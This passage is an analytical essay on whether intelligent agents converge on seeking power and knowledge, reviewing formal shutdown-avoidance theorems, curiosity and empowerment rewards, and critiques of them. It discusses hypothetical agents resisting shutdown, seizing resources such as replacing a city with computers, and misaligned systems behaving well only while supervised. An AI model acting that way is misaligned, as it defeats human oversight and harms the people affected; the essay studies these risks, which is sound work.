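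Turner and Tadepalli add a qualification in a footnote, citing an essay Turner published that year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that a trained agent need not value reward. Training uses reward to adjust the agent's neural network, but the trained agent may pursue something else in a new situation. A theorem about what is optimal for a reward function therefore applies to a trained agent only if that function also describes the agent's goals.

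In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) instead consider the goals a trained agent might have, which include every goal that would explain its behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, designers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit that behaviour. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

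Suppose such an agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and every state it can reach from there is also new. Its behaviour in training doesn't reveal how it values any of these states. If a goal makes shutting down best, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training just as well, but it makes carrying on best, because a sufficiently patient agent gains more from many visits to a rewarding state than from one. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90%, as at the fork.

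This result relies heavily on the assumption that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit. Krakovna and Kramar list it among the simplifications they would like others to relax. Real training seems unlikely to work that way. The CoinRun agent learned a simple rule, to run to the end of the level, rather than one of the countless goals that fit its training but would have it act arbitrarily on each new level. An agent that had learned to stop when asked in thousands of settings might well do the same in a new one, but it might not, and the theorem doesn't show which is more likely.

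### Four kinds of power

Tarsney uses decision trees that end after a finite number of steps, and assumes less than Turner about what agents value. In Turner's model, rewards add up over time, whereas Tarsney's agents may rank final outcomes in any way. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random, with every reshuffling of the values among outcomes equally likely. Any pattern of values is possible except complete indifference.

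Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. When a random agent chooses between two situations, one of which gives it more power, a weakly convergent kind of power is one that it is at least as likely to choose as to refuse. It is more likely than not to choose a strictly convergent kind, and practically certain to choose an absolutely convergent one. The results depend on what counts as having more power:

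| Kind of power | What the more powerful situation offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | More than the other offers, in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, but after relabelling outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, but after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

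Suppose a theorem prover is offered a second computer that is only useful for geometry. With it, the prover could still do everything it could do before, so this is power by inclusion. A prover whose goals involve geometry will take the computer, and one that is indifferent can be assumed to choose at random. A prover with randomly chosen goals is therefore more likely than not to take it.

Interiority would require something more generally useful, such as computing time that improved the prover's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that was. Any prover with preferences would strictly prefer to have the extra time and would run some risk to get it. If the time raised the prover's expected utility from 60 to 80, but a failed attempt to get it left the prover with zero, trying would be worthwhile as long as the chance of failure was below 25%.

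Relabelling weakens the result because extra options may all be of the same kind. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down lets the agent choose either a 1/3 chance of A and a 1/2 chance of B, or a 1/6 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. Both of these options favour B. The chance of C is always 1/6, so only the preference between A and B matters. Agents that prefer A to B go up and agents that prefer B to A go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

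### Why power has no complete ranking

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they seldom meet the conditions for inclusion or interiority. Tarsney proves that no scale of power can rank every pair of situations so that a random agent always tends to choose the higher-ranked one. For some ways of drawing the agent's goals, any such scale will sometimes favour the situation the agent is less likely to choose.

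His proof compares two kinds of control. With three outcomes, an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving an equal chance of the other two, or raise one to a 3/5 chance, leaving 1/5 for each of the others:

| Values of the three outcomes | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that finds only one outcome bad does better to rule that outcome out, while an agent that finds only one outcome good does better to make that outcome more likely. Reshuffling which outcomes are good and bad doesn't settle which choice is more common, because it never turns one kind of agent into the other.

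Predicting the choice requires an assumption about how values are distributed. If the worst outcome is worth 0, the best 1 and the middle one m, ruling out the worst is better whenever m is above 1/3. If all three values are drawn independently and evenly from the same range, this happens in 2/3 of cases. But that figure depends on the assumption, and if good outcomes were rare, most agents would choose to boost a good one instead.

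Absolute power avoids the problem, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty gets the full value of 1 whether it is easy or hard to please. Both agents would therefore rank absolute power at least as high as any alternative. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but a 99% chance of bringing about any outcome the agent chooses is almost as good, since it is worth at least 0.99 to either agent.

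The two agents would still accept different risks to gain absolute power. Suppose the alternative is boosting one outcome, and a failed attempt at absolute power is worth nothing. The hard-to-please agent, which could have 3/5 without making the attempt, should accept up to a 40% chance of failure. The easy-to-please agent already has 4/5 and should accept no more than 20%. If the easy-to-please agent could rule out the bad outcome instead, it would have everything it wanted and should run no risk.

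Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In a world of many competing agents, seeking power carries risks and rules out a quiet private life, so it is harder to predict whether an agent will seek it.

One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without leaving others with less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict starts when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

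### Gallow's three biases

Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws an agent's desires at random, but lets the agent care about what it does as well as where it ends up. For example, a system that calculates the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over more computers, even if the extra computers would let it calculate faster. Gallow thinks a model should allow such preferences, because real agents can have them.

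Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the result at the fork, where the agent makes a second choice after going right. With three or more actions, he finds a slight bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a certain outcome and two others are coin tosses between different pairs of outcomes. If the value of each outcome is drawn from the same bell curve, the certain action is best about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. This is because a coin toss is worth the average of two values, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single value.

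Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. The first is on Bostrom's list, though *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes it. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. The preference for certainty may even work against cognitive enhancement, because an agent cannot easily foresee what it will decide once it is more intelligent. It may also work against survival, because a highly disruptive agent may leave more to chance by surviving than by dying.

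He is also unimpressed by definitions that make power automatically useful. An ability that requires no sacrifice is never a disadvantage, but neither are free birthday candles, which nobody expects superintelligent robots to collect. Tarsney answers that simple results can still be informative. His definitions do not refer to an agent's own goals, and they imply that agents will sometimes make sacrifices or take risks for power.

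Both sides draw goals at random, and goals drawn this way are mostly patternless, unlike ordinary goals. Gallow draws the value of each possible world independently, so the value of a world with a finished proof and ten computers is unrelated to the value of a world with the same proof and eleven computers. Someone who wants a proof would normally value both worlds highly. The draws at the fork have the same problem. Gallow's result is therefore weak evidence that an agent with an ordinary goal would be indifferent to resources, and the 2/3 and 90% figures are equally weak evidence that it would seek them.

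Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, answers Gallow without drawing goals at random. Like Russell's coffee robot, an agent whose goal takes time to achieve is less likely to succeed if someone switches it off before it finishes, however common or rare such goals are. An agent that regards its goal as settled, and sees no benefit in being corrected, therefore has some reason to make humans less likely to override it, but an agent that expects people to catch its mistakes may have reason to make them more likely to. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive and not its size, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

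The size of an agent's interest in power matters because its other values can outweigh that interest, as Thorstad's do when he leaves the bank alone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take the dangers of AI seriously, give the example of a state that seeks power but spares its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of their people.

### Dreamland and reshuffled goals

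Thorstad accepts Turner's mathematics but denies that it supports predictions of catastrophe. A system could resist being switched off because it wants to save whales, and it would count as seeking power just by putting itself in a better position to save them. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that the system would need to disempower people to achieve its goals.

He also suggests that designers could give agents more to do after shutdown by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can wander around but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything in the two rooms, so Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. By the simple counting rule, 97% of random agents would choose a Dreamland with 97 outcomes over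 three outcomes elsewhere.

If defenders accept this conclusion, designers have an easy way to keep AI systems out of trouble. Defenders are more likely to object that a sensible agent would regard all this sheep-counting as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but it means that the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what an agent will do, so little follows from shutdown being only one state.

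A defender could say that outcomes should count separately only if the agent cares about the difference. If its goals concern the outside world, all of Dreamland counts as roughly one outcome, because nothing outside changes. An active agent can produce many different outcomes, so staying active still has the advantage. This is a good reply, but it depends on an assumption about what the agent wants, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

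Thorstad's other objection is that an agent's reshuffled values matter only if it could easily have had them. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less would choose shutdown, because it acts on the values it has, even though most reshufflings of them would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him eager to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more reshufflings that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

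The comparison is convincing for an agent whose values came from a process that favours some values over others, as upbringing does. It is less reassuring for an AI system whose training didn't cover the relevant situations. People learn from many related experiences not to rob old ladies, but an AI system might not have had comparable experience of being able to prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to have learned enough about morality to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. But a system could understand what people value without sharing those values, so his argument works only if training affected what the system wants as well as what it knows.

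### What ignorance of an agent's goals can support

Defenders of the theorems can reply that nobody knows what goals a future AI system will have. Turner and colleagues say that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. Tarsney designed his random agent to represent this ignorance, but he doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be close to random.

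If we knew only that an agent would plan well for the distant future, it would be reasonable to expect it to keep its options open. But we usually know more, because developers choose the training tasks, reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, and observe the results. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that harmful power-seeking may still be difficult to avoid.

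The answer in Dreamland also depends on how we divide up the outcomes, and the answer in Tarsney's three-outcome example depends on how common good outcomes are. Someone who knew nothing about an agent's goals wouldn't know either of these things, so the 90% figure for a branch with nine outcomes is not a forecast about any real system.

The reply works better as an argument for caution. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. A developer who can't rule out dangerous goals has good reason to test a system carefully before giving it the means to resist shutdown, even if most systems would be harmless.

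Defenders need an argument about training to make a prediction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers one. A system with misaligned goals might behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. This could explain how dangerous goals survive training, but a system that wanted to do what people asked could earn the same rewards. Defenders therefore also need a reason to expect misaligned goals to arise.

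Trainers can also work against power-seeking directly. Tarsney points out that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself. He suggests that, to someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, this is as likely as the agent liking it. But developers can try to train in the dislike, and few have any reason to do the opposite. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), expects that systems that plan strategically for problematic objectives will, by default, have incentives to gain power that show in their behaviour. But he takes seriously the possibility that training them not to seek power in unintended ways isn't very hard if people try, and notes that human evolution involved no such effort.

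## Agents given curiosity or control as their goal

Some developers have a good reason to make an agent seek knowledge or influence for its own sake. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a maze of nine rooms and rewarded it only for reaching the last room. The agent, learning by trial and error, never reached that room, so it had no reward to learn from. When they added a reward for curiosity, agents typically learned to reach the room every time.

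An agent can be built with a reward for learning or for having influence, separate from any outside task. Such a reward is called an intrinsic motivation, and it makes knowledge or control a final goal. If intelligence alone produced this drive, nobody would need to add it, so it matters whether the drive in each theory follows from something else or is built into the goal.

### Rewarding surprise

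In the simplest form of artificial curiosity, an agent's world model predicts what the agent will see after each action, and the reward is the size of the prediction error. As the model learns about a place, the error there shrinks, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere else.

Burda and colleagues gave agents only this reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Although the agents were never rewarded for the game's score, one version scored more than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because designers build games so that players meet new things as they progress. In a few games, novelty had little to do with points, and a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

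The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nobody rewarded survival. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying only sent the agent back to the beginning, which was unrewarding because it was familiar and easy to predict. In *Breakout*, for example, losing every life restores the wall of bricks to a pattern the agent has seen many times. Curiosity led to something like self-preservation here, but that result depended on what followed death. If losing had led to an unfamiliar level, the same reward would have encouraged the agent to lose.

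A large prediction error doesn't always mean the agent has something to learn. Suppose a television switches to one of ten channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect model could give each channel only a 10% chance, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors would keep being rewarded for pressing the button. When Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze, it drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs.

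*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) interprets the curiosity reward as a rough estimate of the value of information. The estimate is reasonable when errors shrink with experience. It fails when the agent is in front of the television, because watching more channels doesn't help the agent make better decisions later.

### Rewarding progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described agents rewarded for prediction error in 1990, and in 1991 he proposed rewarding them for improving their predictions instead. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) states the idea in terms of data compression. An agent stores everything it has observed, keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it, and is rewarded for each bit it saves.

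Suppose the agent has seen 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Before it notices the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. Afterwards it can store a rule that takes, say, 50 bits, so it gets a reward of 950. It gets no further reward from the same digits. It never gets a reward from a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, because no rule will shorten it. Schmidhuber's agent would therefore be bored both by a dark room, which it can already predict, and by a screen of white noise, which it can't learn to predict.

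Progress is hard to measure while it is happening. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several measures in a simulated world of 900 cells. Each cell shows the agent a picture made of 200 pixels, each either on or off. In half of the cells the picture never changes, and in the other half it is random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they tested how well the agent's world model predicted the fixed pictures. A model that guessed halfway between on and off for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07.

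| What the agent's reward was based on | Average final error |
|---|---|
| Size of the prediction error | 7.11 |
| How rarely it had visited a cell | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one learning step | 2.94 |
| No reward (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above the estimated noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned almost nothing useful, because it soon spent all its time among the random pictures. An agent rewarded for improvement after one step did better, but still worse than one that wandered at random. A single before-and-after comparison is a noisy measure of lasting learning.

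Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can. The agent's reward is the model's current error minus that estimate, so the reward falls to about zero for random pictures. In the last 5,000 steps, this agent spent 71% of its time among the fixed pictures, compared with 43% for an agent that moved at random. The world was small and had no obstacles, which made random movement unusually effective. Even so, a designer who tries to make an agent curious can easily make it curious about the wrong things.

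Schmidhuber argues that curiosity is instrumentally useful because patterns in the past usually help to predict the future. He therefore thinks every intelligent system with future goals should be motivated to look for such patterns. He accepts that an ideal learning method would discover for itself when curiosity was useful. He still argues for building curiosity in, because real agents have limited computing power and may rarely receive any other reward, so learning this from scratch could take too long. He acknowledges that curiosity can sometimes be harmful, but sets those cases aside.

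His agent's drive to learn therefore comes from its designer, who made knowledge a goal in itself because it is usually useful for reaching other goals. Like the mathematician who reads because he likes to know, the agent would keep learning after the knowledge stopped being useful, as long as it found new patterns.

### Agents that want only to know

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Somebody has to define a reward for AIXI, which then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward and updates the weights as it observes the results.

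*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces reward with the goal of exploring the world completely, so the agent doesn't need a "teacher" to provide rewards. The agent's behaviour depends on how its designer defines knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares an entropy-seeking agent, whose goal is to make observations it can't predict, with an information-seeking agent, whose goal is to make observations that change its beliefs about how the world works.

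Suppose both agents can toss a coin they know is fair or pull a lever they know always opens the same door, though they think it is equally likely to be the left door or the right. Each toss has an entropy of one bit but gives no information about how the world works. The first pull of the lever gives one bit of information, and later pulls give none. The entropy-seeking agent could therefore toss the coin forever, while the information-seeking agent would pull the lever once and then look for something else to study.

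Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, prove that an ideal information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information. It also comes to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and it avoids inescapable traps, because falling into one would prevent it from learning about anything outside. Permanent shutdown would also prevent it from learning, so such an agent would have a reason to resist it, much as Russell's robot would because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

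A chess robot whose only goal was a high count of wins could change the number instead of winning games. An information-seeking agent would have less reason to cheat by controlling its own sensors, because it would already know what they were about to show and so would learn little.

AIXI and a knowledge-seeking agent can start with the same beliefs about possible worlds and plan equally well, differing only in what they try to maximise. Knowledge-seeking agents learn about their environment more effectively because they concentrate on exploring. Orseau notes that AIXI can settle into behaviour that isn't the best available. In this framework, even unlimited computing power doesn't make an agent explore everything, and the drive to do so comes from changing the agent's goal to gaining knowledge.

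### Active inference and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston offers a more ambitious theory, which tries to derive curiosity from what any living thing must do to stay alive. A living thing can survive only in a limited range of conditions. A fish, for example, has to stay in water. Friston describes staying within this range as avoiding surprise. He defines the surprise of an observation as the negative logarithm of the probability that the creature's model assigns to that observation.

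Calculating surprise exactly is usually too hard. Friston proposes that organisms instead minimise variational free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise. An organism can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes, or by acting so that its observations fit what it expects. Friston calls this account active inference.

A well-known objection is that such a creature should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the creature's model. If an animal's model assigns a 1% probability to darkness without food, each observation of it carries about 6.6 bits of surprise. At 99%, the surprise would be only about 0.01 bits, and the animal would do well to stay.

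This answers the objection, but only by putting the animal's wants into its expectations. A starving animal has plenty of evidence that it won't find food. If it goes on expecting food whatever the evidence, and acts to make the expectation come true, the expectation is working as a preference. Evolution or a designer could have supplied that preference, but a more accurate world model would not.

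The theory's account of curiosity uses a further quantity, expected free energy, which agents are supposed to minimise when they choose a plan. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split it into two terms:

G = −E[log p(o)] − E[information gain]

Here E is the average over the outcomes the agent expects if it follows the plan, and p(o) is the probability of observation o under the agent's preferences. The preference term is low when the agent expects to observe what it wants. The information term lowers G further when the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state of the world.

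Suppose an agent can eat a snack or read a sign that shows which of two equally likely doors is unlocked. Its preferences give probability 0.4 to tasting food, 0.3 to a sign pointing left and 0.3 to a sign pointing right. Eating teaches it nothing about the doors, whereas the sign gives it one bit of information:

| Option | Preference term | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
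| Eat the snack | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Read the sign | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 |

The agent reads the sign, although it would rather taste food. If its preferences gave food a probability of 0.6 and each sign 0.2, it would eat, because the snack would have the lower total (0.74, compared with 1.32 for the sign).

Supporters of active inference defend this formula by arguing that an organism that minimises free energy must expect its future actions to minimise it too, because otherwise it would choose actions that didn't. The organism can't know what it will observe, they say, so it has to minimise the free energy it expects.

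Millidge and colleagues reply that there is more than one way to extend free energy into the future. Their version, the Free Energy of the Future, applies the ordinary formula to a future moment under a given plan and averages over the observations the agent expects. Like ordinary free energy, it is never lower than the surprise it is meant to limit, so reducing it forces expected surprise down.

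Expected free energy looks almost the same, but it uses the agent's beliefs from before the observation where the other formula uses its beliefs from after it. This substitution subtracts the expected information gain:

Expected free energy = Free Energy of the Future − expected information gain

The information term therefore comes from how expected free energy was defined. In the example, the Free Energy of the Future is 1.32 for the snack and 1.74 for the sign, so an agent that minimised it would eat the snack. Expected free energy is also usually lower than the expected surprise, so an agent can reduce it without becoming less likely to be surprised.

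Millidge and colleagues still think the information term is useful. They derive it instead by having the agent minimise the gap between the future it predicts and the future it wants. This agent has desires from the start, so the derivation doesn't show that a system without desires would become curious. They also leave open whether there is a better derivation from the original, continuous-time version of Friston's theory.

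They suspect that a fully principled account would have to consider several connected moments, so that an agent could learn something now and use it later to get what it wants. Such curiosity would be a means to an end, as in Good's theorem. For now, active inference agents seek information for its own sake because their designers chose a formula that rewards it.

### Measuring control with empowerment

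In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to measure how much control an agent has without referring to any task. They called it empowerment, and defined it as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later senses:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's choice of actions and S is what it senses afterwards. The mutual information, I, measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its available actions. If each action always has the same result, the maximum is log₂ of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart.

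Suppose an agent can step to any of the four neighbouring squares or stay where it is, walls block its way, and it can sense which square it is on. After three moves in a long corridor one square wide, it can be on any of seven squares. In the middle of a large open room it can be on any of 25:

| Starting place | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Closed end of a corridor | 4 | 2.0 bits |
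| Middle of a corridor | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Corner of an open room | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Middle of an open room | 25 | 4.6 bits |

An agent that maximised empowerment would leave the corridor and move away from the walls. It would also acquire resources. With only enough battery for one move, it can reach five squares from the middle of the room, which gives it 2.3 bits of empowerment. Enough battery for three moves doubles that to 4.6 bits. A key to a nearby locked door would let it reach still more squares.

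Empowerment isn't vulnerable to random noise the way prediction error is. Suppose an agent can turn a lamp on or off, but the lamp does the opposite of what the agent chose 10% of the time. The agent's empowerment is about 0.5 bits, instead of the one bit it would have with a reliable lamp. If the lamp did the opposite half the time, it would be equally likely to be on or off whatever the agent chose. The agent's empowerment would then be zero, even though the agent couldn't predict the lamp's state.

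A television with a good remote control would be more of a problem. If a single press could select any of 1,000 channels, the remote would give the agent about ten bits, far more than it gets from standing in the middle of the room. The measure counts every difference the agent can sense, including ones that nobody would care about. The measure also gives the agent no reason to use its options, so an agent in the middle of the room can reach 25 squares but gains nothing from going to any of them.

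Designers decide how many moves ahead to count and which sensors matter, and both choices can change where the agent goes. Empowerment precisely defines one kind of influence, but the definition doesn't give an agent with some other goal any reason to maximise it.

### Causal entropic forces

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer made a stronger claim about control in *Causal Entropic Forces*, which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2013. They proposed that a physical force could produce intelligent behaviour by pushing a system towards states that leave it with many possible futures. To calculate the force, they consider all the paths the system might follow up to some time limit:

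S = −Σ P(path) log P(path)

F = T × (the slope of S)

S is the entropy of the paths, which is high when many paths are about equally likely. The force F pushes the system in the direction that increases S fastest, and T sets the strength of the push.

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle moved to the middle of a box, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced. The balancing fits their theory because an upright pole can easily fall either way, while a hanging pole takes work to raise. In another simulation, a disc used a smaller disc as a tool to free a third from a tube too narrow for the first to enter. Two discs also cooperated to pull an object within reach. The researchers had not specified any of these results as goals.

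Wissner-Gross suggested in interviews that intelligent behaviour might come from trying to gain control over the future, which would make the drive for control more basic than intelligence rather than a result of it. But ordinary physics doesn't supply the force that balanced the pole in his simulations with Freer, since a real pole falls over if nobody balances it. They added the force themselves, together with an accurate way of working out where each path would lead. To behave the same way, a real cart would need a motor, a world model and a program for keeping its options open.

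Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the mathematics doesn't explain even the simplest demonstrations. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. If the same amount of noise acts on the system everywhere, the paths from every starting point have the same entropy, so the slope of S is zero, which makes the force zero.

For example, suppose a walker tosses a fair coin to decide whether each step goes left or right. Over ten steps there are 1,024 equally likely paths, with an entropy of ten bits, wherever the walker starts, so it has no reason to move to the middle of the room. Walls that bounce it back don't change this, because each bounced path is a mirror image of the path it would have taken without the wall. Absorbing walls would matter, but Wissner-Gross and Freer state that theirs were elastic.

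Kappen's calculation treats time as a series of small steps. In continuous time the entropy becomes infinite. He says one could instead compare the paths with those of a reference system, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. He allows that his objection might not apply to the tool and cooperation demonstrations if part of the system's state was hidden, because the simple sum over steps would no longer apply. The objection would still apply to the particle and the pole.

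A different definition could produce the behaviour they describe. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the principle as giving every available path the same probability. Suppose a walker takes three steps, each left or right, and can't step through a wall. It has eight possible paths in the open but only three from a square beside a wall. If all available paths are equally likely, moving into the open raises its entropy from 1.6 bits to 3. This definition counts the walker's options instead of following the noise that acts on it.

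*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) connects the two approaches by describing a version of the force that is close to empowerment. In this version, the agent can choose only its first action and ignores future variation it can't control, which would remove any attraction to pure noise. This version also makes the theory a proposal about what an agent should maximise, and leaves the choice of goal to the agent's builder.

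The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the theory in *The New Yorker* in 2013. They regarded the demonstrations as toy problems that came nowhere near supporting a general theory of intelligence. They also pointed out that intelligent creatures often give up options on purpose. People who marry, for example, limit their later choices, which can be sensible.

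Marriage opens up some possibilities and closes others, so whether it gives someone more options depends on which differences we decide to count. The same was true when Thorstad filled Dreamland with ways to count sheep. Most people who marry want a particular future and aren't counting the possible ones.

### The claim that universal agents maximise empowerment

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) is a theoretical paper that tries to show that an ideally intelligent agent would come to maximise control. It starts from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. The paper adds a penalty to this agent's rule for choosing actions, based on the gap between its current policy and the best possible one. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty, and setting λ to zero restores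 the original Self-AIXI.

Empowerment is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so researchers use an estimate called variational empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi relate it to the agent's policy like this:

Variational empowerment = empowerment − the gap between the present and best policies

As the agent learns, the gap between its policy and the best one shrinks to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent gains control as it learns to act well. They also argue that AIXI's planning amounts to minimising expected free energy, which would make it curious as well. On their account, an agent might seek power because it is driven to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, even when power would not immediately increase its reward.

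The result assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can calculate a workable estimate of empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised.

A more serious weakness is that closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment accurate but doesn't necessarily increase empowerment. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for sitting in the corner of the open room. An ideal agent would learn to sit there and close the gap completely. It would correctly estimate its empowerment there as 3.3 bits, although it could have had 4.6 bits in the middle of the room.

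Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer equal short-term reward but different amounts of control. They point out that an agent that wants only reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more control. This is true, but it assumes an agent that already seeks empowerment. They make a good case that a drive for control could exist alongside a desire for reward, but their case that ideal intelligence would produce that drive is weaker.

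### Whether a curious AI would be safe

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI, one that tried to understand the universe, would be the safest kind he could think of. He expected it to favour humanity because a universe with people is much more interesting than one without them.

A curious agent may have some reason to keep people alive, because people are complicated and an agent that killed them all could learn nothing more from watching them. The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues avoids actions that permanently prevent it from learning, so it might hesitate to destroy something it had barely studied. An agent whose only goal was to make paperclips would not have this reason to hesitate.

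Whether an agent would stay interested in people depends on its kind of curiosity. An agent rewarded for prediction error might enjoy our unpredictability, but it could get more reward from a television. Schmidhuber's agent would lose interest once it had found all the patterns it could in human behaviour, or if finding more took too much effort compared with studying something else. It could also create new patterns to discover, for instance by running simple programs, and spend its time on those.

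Being interesting doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Biologists find mice interesting, but they keep them in cages. An agent that wanted to understand people might learn more by putting them in unusual situations than by letting them live as they wished. It might also need only a few people.

More generally, an agent that values knowledge also has uses for resources. It could use metal to build telescopes, energy to run particle accelerators, and land for computers to analyse the results. Suppose it could gain 10 units of knowledge by leaving a city alone and observing it, or 15 by recording what it could and replacing the city with computers. If it valued only knowledge, it would replace the city. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem describes the same problem with the forest, where caring a little about a region isn't enough to make an agent protect it. Hayashi and Takahashi warn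 that even an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of curiosity might seek power.

A curious agent might eventually have little left to learn. If it considers 1,024 theories equally likely and wants only to know which is true, it can gain at most ten bits of information. Once it is 99% sure of one theory and considers the others equally unlikely, it can expect to gain only about 0.18 bits more. A person would probably stop there, but an agent that valued only information would still have a reason to continue, even if that meant building another particle accelerator. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is similar.

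A designer could prevent this by making the agent care about the people who lose their land, or by having it stop when learning more would take too many resources. Both additions are sensible, but they would protect people by limiting the agent's curiosity. Musk's proposal also needs a training method that reliably produces the intended kind of curiosity, which can be difficult. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, several rewards meant to encourage learning left agents knowing less than if they had moved at random.

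## Curiosity and ambition in animals and people

Crows and chimpanzees investigate new objects though nobody programmed them to be curious, and crows also hide food for later. People, the most intelligent animals, have explored nearly all of the planet and taken over much of its land. Intelligent animals are the oldest evidence that intelligence goes together with acquiring knowledge and resources, and they probably help explain why so many people expect a clever machine to seek both.

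A rival explanation is that natural selection produced both intelligence and the drive to acquire knowledge and resources. An animal needs a way to work out where food is, and it needs hunger to make it go and look. Ancestors with both left more descendants, so the two would occur together even if neither caused the other.

One way to test these readings is to offer animals information they can't use. An animal that seeks knowledge because it has worked out that knowledge helps should lose interest, while one that inherited a taste for knowledge may keep seeking it, and may even give up food for it.

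### Monkeys that want to know early

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, describe an experiment with two rhesus macaques. On each trial, a monkey chose between two coloured targets by looking at one. One colour led to a symbol that showed whether a big or a small drink of water was coming, and the other led to a symbol that gave no information about the drink. The drink came a few seconds after the choice, and the two sizes were equally likely whichever colour the monkey had chosen.

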